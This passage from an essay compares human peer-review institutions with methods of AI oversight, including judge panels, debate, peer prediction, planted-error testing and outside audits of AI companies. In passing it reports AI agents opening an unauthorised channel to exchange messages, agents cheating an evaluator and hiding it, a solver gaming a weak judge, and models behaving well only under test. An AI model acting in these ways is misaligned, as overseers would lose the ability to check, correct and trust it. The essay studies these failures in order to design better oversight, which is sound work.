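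The same thing happens on a larger scale when many journals rely on the same few models. A conference that used one model for everything would probably look very reliable, because if it repeated the NeurIPS experiment, its two committees would accept nearly the same papers, whereas the human committees differed on half of the list. But both committees would make the same mistakes, and an author the model wrongly rejected would often meet the same objection at the next journal.

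Almost all the evidence so far is about individual reviews. King and Worthington say they didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if journals switched to AI reviewing. AAAI-26 gave every paper an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group and can't show whether the conference chose better papers. It could have tested the effect on decisions by giving AI reviews to a random half of the papers.

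## Which features could carry over to AI oversight

AI oversight is how people check and correct what AI systems produce and do. When an AI system writes a legal opinion or a research report, the people overseeing it are in much the same position as a journal editor. They could borrow features from human institutions, but each feature relies on something about people that may not be true of AI.

### Panels

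A panel improves on its members only if they make different mistakes, and AI judges often make the same ones. If fifteen models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

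In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, finds that a vote among different models can work well when their errors are less correlated, because the wrong answers scatter. Even then, the models sometimes all give the same wrong answer, and no measure of agreement can detect those cases.

Overseers can at least measure how correlated a panel's errors are before relying on it. Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model. Their predictions were off by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, but by less than one point when they used the measured correlation.

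Independence also requires that the judges can't confer. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, describes how about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but in July 2026 found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents weren't judging work, but AI judges that found such a channel could agree on their verdicts in advance.

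### Fresh judgments and planted errors

An AI model can review the same report several times with no memory of earlier reviews, so an overseer can show it the report with the author's name, with someone else's name and with no name, then compare the verdicts. Removing the name may not hide the author if the model recognises the report from its training data or recognises the writing style of a related model.

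The same method works for other biases. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers to see whether it swayed AI judges. They measured a bias of 0.55 in a very small model and still found about 0.13 in much stronger ones.

Planted errors show whether a reviewer notices real faults, and AI makes this test cheap enough to run continuously. If a model catches 60% of the planted errors, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 errors and about 3 points with 1,000. The results also show which models miss the same errors, information an overseer needs when choosing a panel.

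Overseers can also test the whole system this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues to instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the usual checks catch the sabotage.

Planted errors are a fair test only if the judge can't tell them from real ones. A model that recognises the test might be careful only during the test. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents in the OpenAI incident cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, so overseers can't take an AI's good behaviour under test for granted.

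### Debate as a kind of appeal

Appeals work partly because the losing side has a reason to find the mistake. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed a similar method for AI called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) explains that a system has a reason to tell the truth if it knows its opponent can expose a lie. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

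Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, often chosen at random. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this makes debate look good too easily, since hearing both sides should beat hearing only the wrong side half the time. They measure how much a system gains by arguing for the truth:

advantage of truth = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

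Truth's advantage is ln(p_true/p_false), where p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI argues for that instead. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the advantage is 0.29. In a small test with 100 school mathematics questions, debate gave truth the largest advantage, and consultancy did worse than leaving the judge alone.

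In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so long exchanges may not be worthwhile.

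Tests with human judges are rarer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology. In the main debate experiment, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

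That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower than the other group, so it had more room to improve. The best results came from combining people's separate votes after the debate and giving confident people more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting people discuss the debate added nothing.

Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after it, but that drop could be chance. When seven different models with different personas discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Seven copies of one model did not improve, and those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right.

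Developers can also use debate to train AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Training it alongside a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained it with an answer key. But critics without a word limit soon learned to win by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards longer criticism. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer.

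All of these experiments used questions with known answers because researchers needed those answers to score the judges. In a dispute over whether a research question was worth asking, the critic may have no decisive fact to point to. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests having AI systems cooperate to reduce a dispute to simpler points that the judge can check. This cooperation is more like an appeal than a contest of persuasion is, but it still depends on having a point that someone can check.

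### Peer prediction

Another approach rewards judges according to how well their answers predict one another's. In a talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle from the American SAT exam of 1982. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3?

On one exam question, the obvious answer was three but the correct answer was four, and even the person who set the exam got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, while those who say three will expect others to agree with them. If you ask people for their own answer and their guess about everyone else's, you can therefore identify the better mathematician without solving the problem yourself.

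The version for AI has three roles. One model gives an answer, a second gives its own, and a third predicts the second model's answer before and after seeing the first's. The first model's score is

log P(second answer, given the first) − log P(second answer)

If the third model raises its probability for the second answer from 0.5 to 0.8 after reading the first answer, the first model scores log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. An uninformative answer leaves the prediction unchanged and scores zero.

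Qiu and colleagues used this method to retrain a model that earlier training had made deceptive. The model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the method restored most of its lost truthfulness even when the predicting model had only 135 million. AI judges that scored answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

In theory, honest answers are an equilibrium under this method, meaning that no model gains by lying if the others are honest. But this result assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related, or that the pool of models is large and diverse. It also guarantees only honest answers, which may be wrong. If every model overrates the same fashionable technique, each one's praise helps predict the others' praise, and all of them score well.

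Judges can also agree on something easier to assess than quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade one another's essays. They could all base their marks on length or grammar, and agree without reading the essays properly. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the judges' reports can rule this out, and recommend occasional checks by a trusted grader. A judge gets a reward for matching the trusted grade when there is one and a flat payment otherwise. Careful work then pays if

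p × B × (a − b) > c

where p is the chance of a check, B is the bonus, a and b are the chances that a careful and a careless judge match the trusted grade, and c is the cost of being careful. If care costs $30, the bonus is $500, and the chances of matching are 80% and 50%, the grader has to check more than one report in five. Gao and colleagues show that this simple scheme needs fewer checks than adding peer prediction to it. For AI judges, the bonus could be a training reward, but someone trustworthy still has to do the checking.

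### Something to lose

Licences, reputations and liability all depend on someone having something to lose. A doctor who harms patients, for example, can lose their career. Törnberg points out that people can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent, so one with a bad record can return under a new name. He proposes holding the agent's operator responsible instead, and keeping records of which model did what.

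Some researchers have proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors, with exams and supervised practice. An exam could be more informative for a model than for a doctor, because the result applies to every identical copy. But the result would no longer apply once the company changed the model, and a weakness the exam missed would affect every hospital using the model.

A doctor's licence becomes harder to interpret when a model drafts the diagnosis and the doctor signs it. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, suggests several responses, including licences for particular ways of working with AI. Pilots already need a rating for a particular type of aircraft as well as a licence. Lovén also suggests strict liability, under which whoever signs the result pays for any harm, even if they weren't negligent.

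Public rankings give AI models a reputation, but a company can choose which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, criticised Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, for letting some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. This is another form of rating shopping. If a company tests ten equally good versions, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, by luck alone.

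### Who audits the AI companies?

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the underlying agreement nonbinding.

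If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will be in the same position as the Gujarat factories before the reform. Bodkin and colleagues cite Hadfield and Clark's proposal to have government-licensed private regulators check AI developers. A licence could exclude incompetent auditors, but similar safeguards didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would address the conflict of interest more directly.

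METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Its reviews show what expert review looks like when no measurement can settle whether an AI company is safe enough. Anthropic gave the reviewers both redacted and unredacted drafts of its first report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). It then published the report with METR's review and an internal one (Bowman, Wagner et al., *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In a May 2026 review of a later report, METR updated its opinion to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, much as a journal referee reassesses a revised manuscript.

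Anthropic argued in its first report that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Nobody can check such a claim against outcomes in time to act on it, so a reviewer has to assess the evidence behind it. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, using outside research, its own measurements of the model, and evidence that Anthropic hadn't made public.

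METR's reviews still depend on what Anthropic is willing to share. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories, an outside reviewer who disagrees with the company can ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They want companies to name the person responsible for each decision and to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI's help. If the people responsible couldn't, they would have to pause the work that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. Nobody has tested this at an AI company, and the auditors' grades could be as noisy as those of any oral exam.

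### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg draws on research about human institutions to propose seven principles for groups of AI agents. He applies them to research that agents carry out and review themselves.

| Principle | Proposal for AI research | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submissions | Superficial reviews |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Editors play safe |
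| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether work is sound separately from whether it matters | Universities and funders may still want one verdict |
| Independence | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their views before conferring | Different models can share errors |
| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and replications earn rewards | Pointless challenges |
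| Human direction | People set goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever is easiest to measure |
| Adaptation | Researchers compare different rules and revise them | Agents find informal ways around the rules |

Törnberg presents these features as hypotheses. He has a stake in the idea because he runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that uses five of them. But the hypotheses are easier to test with AI in one way. Researchers can put identical groups of agents under different rules, which they can't do with human committees because any two contain different people.

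### When submitting costs almost nothing

Many institutions rely on good work being hard to produce. A researcher who needs a year to write a paper can't send a journal a hundred of them. Lovén argues that AI has made competent-looking judgment easy to produce, while checking it and getting people to accept it as legitimate have become the scarce parts. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives some early signs of this change. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

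Naito's model compares the hours of review that submissions require with the hours reviewers have. If capacity stays constant and the load grows at a rate g each year, reviewers run out of time after

t = log(s) / log(1 + g) years

where s is current capacity divided by current load. With 50% more capacity than needed and 30% annual growth, that takes about a year and a half. Doubling the number of reviewers adds only 2.6 years. Naito would cap the load instead, and make larger submissions wait longer, based on features that anyone can count, such as pages. Under his assumed figures, this gains a median of three years over adding reviewers alone.

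A partial lottery could also ration places, but only if each person can enter a limited number of times. Otherwise someone could improve their odds by submitting a thousand AI-written proposals.

AI could also do the reviewing, though Naito points out that someone must then verify the AI reviewer. People can do this without repeating every review, by planting errors for it to find and rechecking a random sample of its reviews. In Naito's model, reviewers never run out of time if their capacity grows as fast as the load. AI could let capacity grow that fast, provided people have good reason to trust its reviews.

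### Are human institutions worth copying?

One objection to this approach is that human institutions are too unreliable to copy. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed on half of the accepted papers, and referees miss most planted errors, so someone designing AI oversight from scratch would be unlikely to choose review by three unpaid experts working to a deadline.

AI overseers can borrow features from human institutions without copying whole institutions. In experiments, hiding names removed some prejudice, and rechecking helped make auditors more honest. Designers can also learn from the institutions' failures, which show the risks of relying on judges whom nobody checks or whose clients pay them. Debate and peer prediction don't avoid these problems, since debate depends on a judge and peer prediction depends on the models' shared beliefs.

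But this reply doesn't fully answer the objection for AI. If every journal uses the same model, authors lose the second chance they get by submitting elsewhere. And if AI halves the error rate but triples the number of decisions, the number of errors rises by half.

### Judging an AI-written research report

Suppose a health agency receives 200 AI-written research reports a year. One analyzes patient records and claims that a cheap drug slows a disease. The agency has to decide whether to fund a trial long before anyone can know whether the claim is true. It could use the following procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole.

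| Step | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. A named person submits the report and answers for it. Each person may submit only a few a year. | The person has something to lose and can't submit under other names. |
| 2. Software checks the references, recalculates the figures and reruns the analysis. | The agency can get the original data, and the data are genuine. |
| 3. Three models from different companies and two human specialists review the report separately, without knowing who or what wrote it. | Their errors differ enough for five reviews to be worth more than one. |
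| 4. The agency mixes in reports with planted errors and replaces reviewers who miss too many. | Reviewers can't recognise the planted reports, and the errors resemble real ones. |
| 5. An AI critic makes its best short case against the main claim, and the submitter may reply once. | The critic finds faults that the person deciding would miss, and that person checks them. |
| 6. An independent examiner questions the submitter, who can't use AI. | Someone who understands the work is more likely to have noticed its faults. |
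| 7. An official decides and publishes reasons. The submitter can appeal to a different official by pointing to a specific mistake. | The reasons given are the real ones, and the second official is willing to overrule the first. |
| 8. A central fund pays outside scientists to repeat a random sample of the approved studies. | A repeat is affordable and comes soon enough to improve later decisions. |

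The quick checks come first, so that people don't spend hours on a report whose references don't exist. Reviewers record their verdicts before the critic's case can influence them. The official sees each verdict as well as the average, because an average could hide the verdict of the one specialist who noticed that the healthier patients were more likely to get the drug.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If the models share many of their mistakes, as strong models did in Hossain and colleagues' tests, a second and third AI review add little to the first. The agency can use the planted errors to measure how often its own reviewers miss the same ones, and drop a model that adds nothing. It should be slower to drop a human specialist who catches fewer errors overall but finds some that every model misses.

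Step 8 is expensive, but it is the only step that tests the agency's approvals against new evidence. If the agency repeats ten approved studies a year and a fifth of all approved claims are false, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten is false. If only one in twenty is false, the chance is 40%, so the agency may need several years to learn how good its decisions are. Repeating approved studies won't show whether the agency rejected good reports, so it would also need to repeat a few of the rejected studies.
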